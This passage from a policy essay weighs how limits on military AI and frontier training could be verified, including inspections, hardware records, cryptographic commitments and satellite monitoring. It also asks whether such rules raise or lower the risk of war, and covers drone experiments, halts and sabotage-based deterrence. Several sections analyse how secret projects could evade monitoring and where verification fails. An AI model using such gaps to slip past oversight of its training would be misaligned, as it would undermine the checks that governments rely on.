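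Wan and colleagues conclude that agreements without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse when trust fails, but their own examples weaken this claim. New START and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles both had inspections, and both ended anyway. An agreement may also lack inspectors because it doesn't need them, as with the battleship limits of 1922. The 40% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many agreements fail. It also gives a minor regional pact the same weight as New START, and it comes from a two-day research event. The figures do show that states often sign agreements without paying for verification, so a lack of inspectors need not prevent a first agreement on AI.

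### Incident channels

An incident channel needs very little checking. Each government has to judge whether the other reports serious incidents promptly and truthfully, and it can compare those reports with records from its own networks. If a Chinese company's AI agents break into an American hospital, the hospital may notice before China reports it. But Washington would not learn about an accident confined to a Chinese laboratory unless China reported it, and it could not tell whether a report left something out.

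The channel has to work within hours, so both sides need staff on duty around the clock, but this would cost little. The main drawback is that a useful warning may expose secrets, such as which system failed and how an attacker could make it fail again. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, if the sender can tolerate the danger of misuse.

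### Human control over nuclear weapons

A pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons is easy to keep but almost impossible to check. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021) gives three reasons why outsiders can find so little evidence that AI controls a system. Machine learning produces programs that even skilled engineers may be unable to read. A program leaves no visible mark when it runs, and no standard set of parts shows that a machine contains AI. Governments and companies also keep their AI secret to protect their advantage.

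Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent test that would reveal harmful behaviour in advance. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

Procedures are also hard to check. A government could invite foreign officers to watch a general make the final decision in an exercise. This would show that a person can decide, but not that one will in a real crisis. The general may also depend on software for the facts. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces and use AI to organise and analyse incoming information. One of the plan's priorities is to include nuclear command and communications. A person could still order every launch in such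 a system while AI determined which warnings that person saw first.

Inspecting the software in a country's nuclear command system could help verify a pledge to keep people in charge of it, but a rival might learn from the inspection how to disable the system. A leader may also have only minutes to respond to a reported attack, too little time for an inspector to confirm that the other side still has people in charge. Governments can describe their procedures and explain accidents afterwards, but otherwise the pledge depends on both sides wanting to keep it.

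The wider understanding that Bessent described, on major military operations, would leave somewhat more evidence because it would cover more decisions. Each government could keep sealed records of who approved each operation and open them if the other complained. But a signature would not show how long the officer had considered the decision, and opening the record might reveal how the operation worked.

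### Rules on autonomous weapons

Inspectors would find it easier to examine a drone than a nuclear command system. Many experts assume that they would have to read all of a drone's software, because any part they missed might contain an AI program that controls its weapons. Mittelsteadt suggests a way to inspect much less. A drone consists of subsystems for navigation, communication, targeting, firing and other tasks, and most of them could remain secret. The inspection would then have four steps:

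1. The owner opens the firing subsystem to inspectors but keeps other parts, such as the operating system, closed.
2. The inspectors assume that every closed part contains AI.
3. They trace where the firing subsystem gets its commands.
4. If a command can come from a closed part, they treat the weapon as one that AI could fire. If commands can come only from a human operator through parts they have examined, the drone passes.

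Inspectors could also look for AI chips and see which subsystems the chips control. To check for later changes, they could calculate a cryptographic hash of the approved software, a short code that changes if the software does. A monitor attached to the drone could measure the faint radiation that electronics give off while running a program and look for unusual patterns. Mittelsteadt calls these methods possibilities and says engineers still have to test whether they would be practical.

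The number of weapons makes this expensive. Suppose an army has 100,000 drones and has illegally altered 1% of them. Inspectors who examine 100 at random have about a 63% chance of finding at least one altered drone, if they always recognise one. They would have to examine about 300 to raise the chance to 95%. But a software update could change every drone the next day, so inspectors would also need continuing access to the fingerprints.

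Harack and colleagues expect that even five years of serious work would improve the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons only from "very limited" to "limited". Drones are hard to monitor because they move around and armies use them for sensitive work. Compliance with limits on the area and duration of an attack would be easier to judge using mission data, but investigators would usually see that data only after people had died, if at all. Civilian users would lose little, since a rule on firing weapons doesn't affect drones that inspect bridges. Militaries would lose the most, especially under enemy jamming.

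### Limits on forces or budgets

Satellites and inspectors can count ships, silos and aircraft, and a check every few months is often enough because such forces take years to build. The cost of inspections can still matter. Under START I, the US–Soviet treaty that took effect in 1994, inspectors stayed at some facilities day and night and examined every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. New START relied on periodic visits and data exchanges instead. Wasil and colleagues suggest this may have been partly because continuous monitoring was expensive, although the two countries also trusted each other more by then. Governments may therefore object to the cost of a particular method even when the whole inspection budget is tiny compared with their military spending.

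Verifying a limit on military AI budgets would require auditors rather than inspectors. Governments usually publish their accounts once a year and may leave out classified spending, and officials can disagree about whether a new radar counts as AI. Full accounts would settle more of these disputes, but they would also reveal to a rival which weapons a government considers most important.

### Limits on frontier training

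Large training runs leave more physical evidence than software in a weapon does, but no single method is enough to verify a limit on them, because each provides different information about a data centre.

**Chip inventories.** Chipmakers, exporters and data-centre owners would report how many advanced chips exist and who has them. Governments could then calculate the most training those chips could do. Running at 40% of full speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about three days to perform the 10²⁴ operations that MIRI's draft would ban, and about eight years to reach the 10²⁷ operations at which two looser proposals would ban training. Inspecting a site with that many chips once a year might therefore be enough for the looser limit but useless for the stricter one. Inventories are least reliable for chips that companies sold before the agreement. Governments would also have to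 decide whether to count the most powerful gaming chips, which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

A rival can use satellite and power data to look for undeclared data centres without permission, by comparing large buildings, cooling equipment and new power lines with the sites a government has declared. This reveals little about what happens inside a data centre, because one that answers millions of chatbot users may use as much power as one that is training a new model.

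**Inspections of data centres.** Inspectors on site can count the chips and check how they are connected. Harack and colleagues think states could organise such visits fairly quickly, but they consider human inspectors too unreliable, and too great a security risk, to be the main method of verification, so they suggest combining visits with other methods. They also advise states not to put AI data centres beside sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors see less of it.

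**Hardware records.** To find out what the chips have computed, a monitor needs records that the owner cannot secretly change. New recording devices could go inside the chips or elsewhere in the data centre, such as in the equipment that carries data between chips. Devices outside the chips can be made without the most advanced factories, so rivals could produce them together or test each other's. It is much harder to prove that a new part inside an advanced chip has no hidden purpose, because inspectors may have to destroy the chip to examine it.

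**Proof without revealing the workload.** Harack and colleagues describe how a company might show that it obeyed a limit without giving a rival its model or data:

1. While the company trains a model, its equipment produces cryptographic commitments, short codes calculated from the data and software it is using. The rival's monitors receive the codes, but they cannot work backwards to the contents.
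2. The company later sends the actual data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there calculate the codes again. If they match the originals, the company has supplied the same data it used in training.
4. A test program checks whether the training obeyed the rules.
5. Only the result of the test leaves the building.

The codes could come from "confidential computing", a security feature already present in some leading AI chips, or from new devices in the network. In theory, either approach could greatly reduce the transparency–security trade-off, but both depend on very strong protection against hackers and continuous monitoring of the hardware. Daley mentions recent research that measured and reduced how much information leaks, but only in six narrow verification tasks.

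Harack and colleagues' estimates of readiness differ considerably between methods:

| Method | When it could be ready |
|---|---|
| Satellites and other national intelligence | Already in use |
| Visits by inspectors | Comparatively quickly |
| Confidential computing | Already available on some leading chips |
| New devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused work |
| New devices inside the chips | Several years, including the time to replace older chips |
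| Verifying rules on data-centre computing as a whole | A few years of serious effort |

In these estimates, Harack and colleagues already allow for developers being able to spread training across many small data centres, algorithms improving quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies using AI for secret work. But the few years begin only when governments start to invest seriously, and the history of nuclear testing suggests that the work could take longer. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, even though arms control institutions already existed.

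The monitors would also have to be fast. Mittelsteadt quotes the American negotiator Paul Nitze, who thought verification should detect a serious violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. Monitors would fail this test if they discovered a forbidden run after the company had finished and copied the model, so Daley wants checks during training and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity. Even perfect records would leave some doubt about what a model can do, because algorithms keep improving and a finished model may do better with more computing time per answer.

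Harack and colleagues give no price for this system and list the cost of using the network devices at scale among the open questions. As a rough guide, an inspectorate ten times as expensive as the IAEA's verification programme would cost about $2 billion a year, or 0.3% of what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest in 2026. Slower computing could cost more than the inspectors. If monitoring made $500 billion worth of data centres 1% less productive, that would be equivalent to leaving $5 billion of equipment idle.

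Lost civilian benefits could be much larger. Vaynman and Volpe note that states do not want to limit valuable civilian uses of a technology. A duty to declare large training runs and a halt could use almost the same inspectors and equipment, but the duty to declare would give up very few of these benefits, while the halt could give up the $500 billion a year assumed earlier.

### Who would bear the burden

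Countries with many data centres would expose the most secrets. Suppose one country has 1,000 large data centres and its rival has 200. If inspectors visit every site, the first country receives five times as many visits. If each country accepts 50 visits instead, inspectors see a quarter of the rival's sites but only 5% of the first country's. Each rule treats both countries equally in one sense, but negotiators on each side could call the other's preferred rule unfair.

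In the agreement that Daley considers, private companies would do much of the verification work. AI laboratories, cloud providers and other operators of large computing clusters would have to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A secretariat run jointly by the United States and China would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something seemed wrong. A cloud provider may worry that this would compromise its customers' privacy, while a laboratory worries that a competitor will learn how it trains its models.

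Keeping records would also be harder for small companies. If it cost every company $5 million a year, it would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. A compute threshold avoids most of this problem by exempting companies that train only small models, though a lower threshold exempts fewer small companies.

Poorer countries have few large data centres to inspect, but also few experts who could judge the evidence. A government without specialists in chip security would have to trust the secretariat when it said that American and Chinese companies had obeyed the rules. If only Washington and Beijing ran the secretariat, other countries would have little influence over its work. More countries share power on the IAEA's board, but still unequally, since 13 of its 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology.

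Members of an AI agreement might share its cost as the IAEA's members do. The IAEA divides its 2026 bill for inspections and related work, about €172 million, between members that pay the base rate and "shielded" members, generally poorer countries that pay less. Inspections may still compete for money with help that these countries want more. The developing countries in the G77 (2026) called for a regular budget that gives equal importance to the agency's three main tasks, one of which is promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology. They also stressed that technical cooperation needs reliable funding; the 2027 target for voluntary contributions to it is €98 million. An AI agreement could similarly offer access to computing power or safe models in return for membership, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. This would add to the agreement's cost, but might persuade countries with little to gain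 from inspections to join.

### What each aim needs, and what remains of a saving

The aims require very different kinds of checking. The table includes export controls, which a country can impose without a rival's agreement, though officials must still track the chips.

| Aim and measure | Checking needed | How soon | Largest cost | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing war: incident channel | Each government compares its rival's reports with its own evidence | Hours | Exposed secrets | Accidents that only one side can see |
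| Preventing war: human control over nuclear use | Governments explain their own procedures, with little outside evidence | Minutes in a crisis | Exposed secrets | How much software shapes a leader's decision |
| Making war less destructive: rules on autonomous weapons | Inspectors trace firing commands and check software | Before use | Lost military capability | Software updates after an inspection |
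| Saving money: limits on forces or budgets | Satellites and inspectors count weapons, and auditors read accounts | Months to a year | Lost military capability | Classified spending |
| Preventing an AI catastrophe: limits on frontier training | Companies keep records, and a joint body compares them with chips and power use | Days for the strictest thresholds | Lost civilian benefits | Uncounted chips, and what a model can do |
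| Keeping a lead: export controls | Exporters and officials track chips and rented computing | Weeks to months | Lost sales | Smuggling and foreign data centres |

To see how these costs add up, suppose two countries agree to cancel $50 billion a year of spending on autonomous weapons and military computing. Extending the earlier formula for substitution, the saving that remains is

N = M(1 − r) − I − H − B

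where

- M is the spending they cancel,
- r is the share of it that they move to replacement weapons,
- I is the cost of inspections,
- H is the cost of protecting secrets, for example by moving military work to separate buildings, and
- B is the value of lost civilian benefits.

If r = 60%, $30 billion of the $50 billion the countries cancelled goes to replacement weapons, leaving $20 billion. Subtracting $2 billion for inspections, $3 billion for protection and $5 billion in lost civilian benefits reduces the saving to $10 billion. These figures are invented, but they show how inspections can be cheap compared with arming and still matter to an agreement. The $2 billion for inspections is 4% of the cancelled spending but equals a fifth of the final saving.

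The saving depends more on replacement than on the inspection budget. Doubling the inspection budget would lower the saving from $10 billion to $8 billion, while raising r from 60% to 70% would lower it to $5 billion, and raising r to 80% would eliminate it. The calculation leaves out lost military capability, which would cancel the $10 billion saving if it raised the yearly chance of a war costing $20 trillion from 1% to 1.05%.

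## Where the aims conflict in limits on military AI

Even an agreement that is easy to verify and that everyone obeys can advance one aim while setting back another. Rules that make war less deadly might tempt leaders to fight more often. A requirement for human control might prevent an accidental war but slow a defence against missiles. Whether such an agreement is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the yearly chance of war (p) compared with how much it reduces the damage (D) or the cost of preparing (C).

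With the invented figures used earlier, p is 1% and D is $20 trillion, so the expected loss from war is $200 billion a year. If an agreement cuts D by a share s, the gain disappears once the chance of war rises to

p′ = p ÷ (1 − s)

A 40% cut lowers D from $20 trillion to $12 trillion, but the expected loss returns to $200 billion if p rises from 1% to about 1.67%. As in the earlier examples of savings, a rise in p from 1% to 1.25% cancels a gain of $50 billion a year when D is $20 trillion.

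Rules on AI weapons would probably reduce D by much less than 40%, because most of the damage in such a war would come from other weapons and economic collapse. If mistakes by AI weapons cause 5% of the damage and the rules prevent 40% of that, D falls by only 2%. A rise in p from 1% to about 1.02% would cancel that gain.

### Why nobody can measure such small changes

Major wars are too rare for anyone to notice a change of this size. The chance of at least one major war in fifty years is about 40% if p is 1% and about 47% if p is 1.25%. Fifty peaceful years after an agreement would therefore be almost no evidence about which figure was right. Even if conditions never changed, historians would need roughly 14,000 years of records at each rate to tell the two apart with confidence.

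Researchers could count crises instead of wars because crises are more common, but they would need to know how often a crisis turns into a war, and AI may change that rate too. Governments also get new weapons, allies and leaders in the years after they sign a treaty, which makes it hard to tell what effect the treaty had.

A computer's estimate would not solve the problem. Paul Scharre told Rodriguez about VRYAN, a Soviet system of the 1980s that estimated the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as the stocks in blood banks. The KGB judged its agents by the information they brought in, so the agents filled the system with bogus reports. Better data would help, but no one could check the estimate. Engineers test an image classifier on pictures whose contents they know, and no comparable set of surprise nuclear attacks exists for testing a warning system.

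Researchers have therefore studied smaller questions, such as whether people approve of a strike more readily when no pilot is in danger.

### Weapons that put fewer soldiers at risk

Leaders lose public support when their soldiers die. Uncrewed weapons remove that risk, and more accurate ones also kill fewer bystanders, so leaders may use force more often. Critics call this a moral hazard, an insurance term for the carelessness of people who know that others will bear the consequences of their mistakes, in this case the people who live where the strikes land.

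In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) tested this on Americans in several experiments. In one, a representative sample of 1,000 adults imagined being the defence secretary and chose between two planned attacks in each of five rounds. The attacks varied at random in their weapon, target, purpose, chance of success, risk to civilians and international support. People preferred drones to ground troops, but a high risk to civilians or a better chance of success affected their choices more. They made little distinction between drones and crewed aircraft.

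In another experiment, 994 people each read a news story about a planned attack by drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Readers' odds of giving the attack their fullest support were 28% lower when it used ground troops than when it used drones. If half the readers would fully support a drone strike, about 42% would fully support the same attack by ground troops. A separate sample of 1,202 online workers showed a similar gap, and neither group clearly preferred drones to crewed aircraft.

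Walsh and Schulzke also tested the moral hazard directly. About 1,150 people read a story about an American attack to help Iraqi troops hold a bridge, and half were told that alternatives, such as flying in more Iraqi troops, were likely to work. Those told this were between 10 and 20 percent less likely to support the attack. The effect was similar for all three weapons, so readers did not ignore the alternatives when the attack involved drones, as they should have if drones made people careless about using force.

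Even the modest preference for drones over ground troops may reflect the kind of conflict rather than the weapon. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, note that leaders may choose drones for conflicts that are especially dangerous for troops. In three experiments, they led people to believe that the weather had determined the choice, and support for drones and ground troops then did not differ.

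These experiments are about starting an attack. Drones may also change what happens afterwards. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Scharre works, asked people about a territorial dispute that involved either drones or crewed aircraft. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* gives these results for 259 members of the American public:

| Action | Approval if drones are involved | Approval if crewed aircraft are involved |
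|---|---|---|
| Sending aircraft into the disputed territory | 52% | 42% |
| Shooting down the rival's aircraft there | 72% | 45% |
| Shooting down the rival's next aircraft after losing one's own | 23% | 64% |

As a crude illustration, if these percentages were the chances that a government would act, a drone flight would have a 17% chance of leading to a loss and a retaliatory shoot-down (72% of 23%), and a crewed flight 29%. Drones would have to fly about 1.7 times as often as crewed aircraft to cause as much retaliation, but approval for sending them was only about 1.2 times as high. The 656 experts in the survey answered much like the American public. Among 263 people in India, whether the aircraft had a crew made no statistically significant difference to answers about shooting it down or retaliating.

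Trained officers seem to react the same way. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) had national security professionals respond to the loss of an American aircraft, varying only whether it had a crew. According to *The Remote Revolution*, from Boston University's Pardee School, no team proposed a retaliatory strike for a drone, while every team chose to retaliate for a crewed aircraft. Real governments have behaved similarly. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

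Drones may therefore cause more clashes but make each clash less likely to escalate. Lin-Greenberg does not claim that they prevent war, and he told Dizikes (2025), in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that the effect of greater autonomy remains an open question. The restraint in his games also followed the loss of a machine. It may not hold when a drone kills soldiers, because their government then has deaths to avenge, whether or not the drone had a pilot.

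None of this is a strong argument against rules on autonomous weapons. A pilot who flies a drone from another continent is as safe as an officer who launches an autonomous one, so if a ban led armies to switch to remotely piloted drones, leaders would be about as willing to use force as before.

### The fear of a terrible war

If leaders avoid war because it would be terrible, making it less terrible could make it more likely. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth $100 billion. Each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning a war, which would cost it $20 billion, win or lose. Each then expects to gain $65 billion − $20 billion = $45 billion by fighting, so both would do better by splitting the territory equally and getting $50 billion each.

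Now suppose new rules cut the cost of war by 40%, to $12 billion for each side. Each then expects $53 billion from fighting. No division of $100 billion can give both countries that much, so they may go to war.

The example depends on at least one country overestimating its chance of winning, because they cannot both have a 65% chance. If each knew its real chance was 50%, it would expect only $38 billion from the less destructive war, and they would still settle. But AI may make such mistakes more common. Scharre notes that a government can count its rival's tanks and ships but cannot easily tell whose drone-control software is better.

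The main evidence for deterrence through fear is that nuclear powers have avoided major wars with each other. Walsh and Schulzke note that many scholars attribute this to the enormous harm a nuclear war would do. But there has been only one period of nuclear peace, and it had other possible causes, including alliances and luck.

Supporters of humanitarian rules can reply that fear deters deliberate war but does little to prevent accidental war. If half of the 1% yearly risk comes from accidents, the chance of a deliberate war would have to more than double, from 0.5% to about 1.17%, to cancel a 40% cut in damage.

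Whether reducing the harm of war makes war more likely also depends on whose losses the rules reduce. A rule that stops drones from mistaking buses for troop carriers saves lives in the country under attack, but it does not make war more attractive to an aggressor who never cared about those lives. The two aims conflict more over measures that protect a country from retaliation, such as Kahn's shelters and missile defences, because those reduce the losses that its own leaders expect.

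### Cheap weapons and a return to crewed forces

Autonomous systems could save money because they need no cockpit, life support or crew. Remotely piloted drones already offer part of this saving. Lin-Greenberg puts the cost of a crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane at $17 million and that of a similarly capable Predator drone at just over $4 million, although the drone's price excludes the people and bases that support it.

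Low prices also let more governments and armed groups afford an attack. Scharre says Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and used them to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. If weapons like these saved $50 billion a year worldwide but raised p by more than 0.25 percentage points, the world would be worse off.

It is unclear whether they would raise p. In this case the cheap weapons helped the invaded country and made Russia's aggression more expensive. Scharre suggests that governments may become overconfident about AI and attack too soon, but also that drones and satellites make surprise attacks harder. Soldiers in Ukraine report that neither army can gather troops for an assault without the other noticing, which helps keep the front line still. But seeing an attack coming does not always prevent it. The United States detected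 Russia's preparations in 2022 and shared the intelligence with its allies, but Russia still invaded.

If a ban pushed armies back to crewed ships and aircraft and cost them an extra $50 billion a year, it would have to lower p from 1% to 0.75% to break even. It might also make some incidents more dangerous, since people in the CNAS survey were nearly three times as likely to approve of retaliation when the aircraft lost was crewed as when it was uncrewed.

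Armies would not have to return to crewed aircraft if remotely piloted drones remained legal. Suppose one person can supervise twenty autonomous drones but can fly only one remotely. An army with 1,000 drones in the air would need 1,000 pilots instead of 50 supervisors. At $100,000 each, the extra 950 people would cost $95 million a year, much less than replacing the drones with crewed aircraft. Losing autonomous drones would matter more where enemy jamming cuts the radio link, because armies might have to send soldiers instead.

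### Human control when a defence has seconds

A person who must approve a decision may notice a problem, but may also take too long. Suppose ten missiles will hit a ship in 30 seconds, and an officer needs five seconds to approve each interception. The officer can approve only six, so four missiles get through. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that only AI could counter an attack by 10,000 drones or hypersonic missiles.

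Armed forces reached a compromise on this decades ago. Scharre explains that some air and missile defences have had an automatic mode since at least the 1980s. On an American warship, people decide when to switch it on, and the system then detects and shoots down incoming threats by itself. Armed forces have seldom used these modes in combat, so there is little evidence of how safe they are. In 2003 the Patriot missile defence system was involved in friendly-fire incidents.

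Choosing when to switch on the automatic mode can be a useful form of human control. Suppose the mode would save 100 lives during an attack, but every day it is on, it has a one in 1,000 chance of shooting down an airliner carrying 150 people. Leaving it on would kill an average of 0.15 people a day. It therefore saves lives overall only when the chance of an attack that day is above 0.15%, so a captain could switch it on near a hostile coast and off in a busy harbour. The threshold should be higher if shooting down a foreign aircraft might also start a war.

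For nuclear weapons, delay is often a benefit. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Protocol required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report a launch to his superiors. He did not, because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and the warning turned out to be false. A single case cannot show how often people catch such errors, and another officer might have followed the protocol. But a government whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack loses little by waiting an extra minute, whereas a ship under attack may not survive the same delay.

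### Defenders who obey a ban their attackers ignore

A ban may also weaken the countries that keep it. With the earlier figures, an aggressive government attacks if its chance of winning is above one in three, so a ban that raised its chance from 30% to 36% would cause a war. A historical example is the maritime law that required submarines to surface and give warning before they sank a merchant ship. Germany initially tried to comply in the First World War, but Lamberth and Scharre note that this left its submarines vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships.

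Ukraine is now the usual example. Russia has a much larger population, economy and army, and Ferguson thinks drones are why it can no longer advance. He writes that Ukraine makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025. He opposes a ban on lethal AI drones because every country would have to comply, and software is easy to hide. Ferguson invests in AI companies, and his strike figures come from Ukrainian officials, but few people doubt that Ukraine depends on drones.

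A ban on autonomous weapons would not necessarily have caused Ukraine to lose the war. Scharre said in October 2025 that people still controlled most drones on the front by radio, and a ban on autonomous targeting would not affect those drones. Nobody has estimated how many of Ukraine's successful strikes required a drone to choose its own target.

Ferguson also rejects the idea that AI helps small countries. He expects military power to depend on drone factories, data centres and training data, which would favour large powers if they organise themselves well. If he is right, a ban that everyone obeyed would help weaker defenders. His objection to a ban is therefore mainly about cheating, and the case of Ukraine supports it only if Russia would have cheated and autonomy would have made a large difference.

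A ban may also weaken armies more the later it comes. Lamberth and Scharre observe that weapons are easier to ban before armies rely on them. Giving up fully autonomous drones would probably weaken Ukraine less now than in five years, when it might have fewer trained pilots and face heavier jamming.

### Exemptions and what they give up

Negotiators can ease most of these conflicts by exempting the uses that a country would find hardest to give up. Each exemption has a price:

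| Exemption | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic defences against missiles and drones | Reactions within seconds | Protection for aircraft that a machine mistakes for missiles |
| Strict human control for nuclear command only | Time to question a warning, and speed elsewhere | Control over fast conventional attacks that could lead to a nuclear crisis |
| Software that guides a drone to a target its pilot has chosen | Drones that work under jamming | Easy verification, because similar software could choose the target too |
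| A right to suspend the ban if an enemy breaks it | A defender's ability to respond in kind | Restraint during the war in which civilians need it |

Exempting missile defences can also revive the problem that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was meant to solve. In the earlier example of a nuclear crisis, a government would lose 100 if the enemy struck first and 90 if it struck first, so striking first was the better choice only if an enemy attack seemed more than 90% likely. Suppose automatic defences could stop half of a weakened enemy's retaliation but only a tenth of a full first strike. The government would then lose 90 if the enemy struck first and 45 if the government did, so striking first would be better if an attack seemed more than 50% likely. Limiting the exemption to short-range defences of ships and bases would mostly avoid this danger, but would leave cities without that protection.

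The exemption for guidance could matter a great deal to an army whose drones are being jammed. If 300 of every 1,000 drones lose their radio link, and software can guide half of those to targets their pilots have already chosen, banning the software would mean 150 fewer strikes. Under the working description from Geneva, such a drone might not count as an autonomous weapon. But the target may change during the final approach, for example if soldiers leave a vehicle and medics climb in.

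Lamberth and Scharre report that Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the 1925 ban on poison gas on the condition that it would no longer bind them if another country broke it. They also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The right to suspend a ban protects a defender only if it has weapons ready to use, but a stock of ready weapons makes breakout easier for everyone.

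Exemptions also make a rule harder to keep. Lamberth and Scharre find that countries at war have generally obeyed complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the First World War, states had banned poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany at first bombed only military targets. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. If an agreement allowed AI weapons to attack tanks but not buses, a single mistaken strike on a bus could end it in the same way.

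Some narrow rules have lasted, such as the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) attributes that ban's success partly to the fact that states still allow "dazzlers", which let armies disable enemy soldiers by blinding them temporarily. Automatic missile defence has no such substitute, since a slower version may not stop the missile.

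## Whether limits on frontier AI raise or lower the risk of war

A halt to frontier training could change the chance of war (p in the formula) even though it would not remove any army's weapons. It would lower that chance if governments would otherwise fight to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but raise it if they ended up fighting to enforce the halt.

### The fear of a rival's decisive lead

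Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence gives a rival that fears for its nuclear deterrent a reason to attack before the system works. The rival could hit data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional missiles. These non-nuclear options make an attack more likely because they seem less likely to bring full-scale retaliation. They think a country could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, could not find the project, or believed they could win the race themselves.

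A halt that both sides trusted would remove this reason to attack. How much it would lower p depends on whether governments would go to war over data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that they would. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They may have no reliable way to destroy a rival's AI programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might alarm leaders as much as those missiles did. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a race would also add to a dispute that could already lead to war.

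These doubts weaken the case for a halt less than they seem to, because the governments most likely to accept a halt are also the ones most likely to consider an attack if there is no halt. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction will neither start a war over it nor sign a halt.

### How a halt could lead to war

A halt needs some way to deal with countries that cheat or refuse to join. Trade sanctions may work too slowly if a project is only months from success, which leaves sabotage and air strikes. Members might then have to attack a country that had not used force against anyone.

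They might also attack a country that had done nothing wrong. Suppose that in an open race there is a 10% chance each year that one country seems close to a decisive lead, and a 5% chance that its rival then starts a war. The race adds 0.5 percentage points to p. Under a halt, suppose there is a 4% chance each year of a serious suspicion of cheating. Secretly breaking a ban looks more hostile than taking another step in an open race, so suppose the chance that such a suspicion leads to war is 10%. The halt then adds 0.4 points, slightly less than the race. But if poor monitoring produces serious suspicions in 10% of years, the halt adds 1 point, twice as much as the race.

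A small hidden project also matters more when everyone else has stopped. Suppose superintelligence requires 100 more units of research. In a race, two leading countries each do 50 units a year and finish in two years, by which time a secret project doing 5 units a year has done only 10. Under a halt, the secret project has no competition, and it finishes in the eighth year if better chips and algorithms raise its output by 30% a year. With a 20% chance of detection each year, it has about a one in five chance of staying hidden for the first seven years. If limits on research and chip production kept its output at 5 units a year, it would need twenty years and would have only about a 1% chance of staying hidden that long.

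Members could reduce the reward for cheating by keeping chips and staff ready to resume work, but these preparations would also make breakout faster for everyone.

Finally, a halt might move the rivalry into military uses of existing models. MIRI's draft would let companies keep running the models they have, so engineers who could no longer train larger ones might adapt them for targeting, cyberattacks or command. Navies similarly built cruisers in place of battleships after 1922. But a race would probably bring more military AI too, as Rendall and colleagues note, so a halt raises p in this way only if it moves more effort into military uses than continued progress would.

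### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers think governments will threaten each other's AI projects with or without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning these threats into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Each government would expect this response and so would not try.

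MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival finishes its AI project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also see sabotage as a route to arms control, because wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and disable the projects responsible.

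To keep the threats from escalating, the proposal would have governments tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, allow some inspections, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals saw the protection as an escalation. They would also build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians.

### Whether sabotage would keep the peace

Governments can sabotage a dangerous project in time only if they notice it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. It might also miss a better algorithm that needed few chips. DeepSeek-R1, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025.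 A government that fears missing a breakthrough may attack on weak evidence, and a rival that expects this may attack first. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, also questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on a mistake. Their reply is more convincing if the inspections come first.

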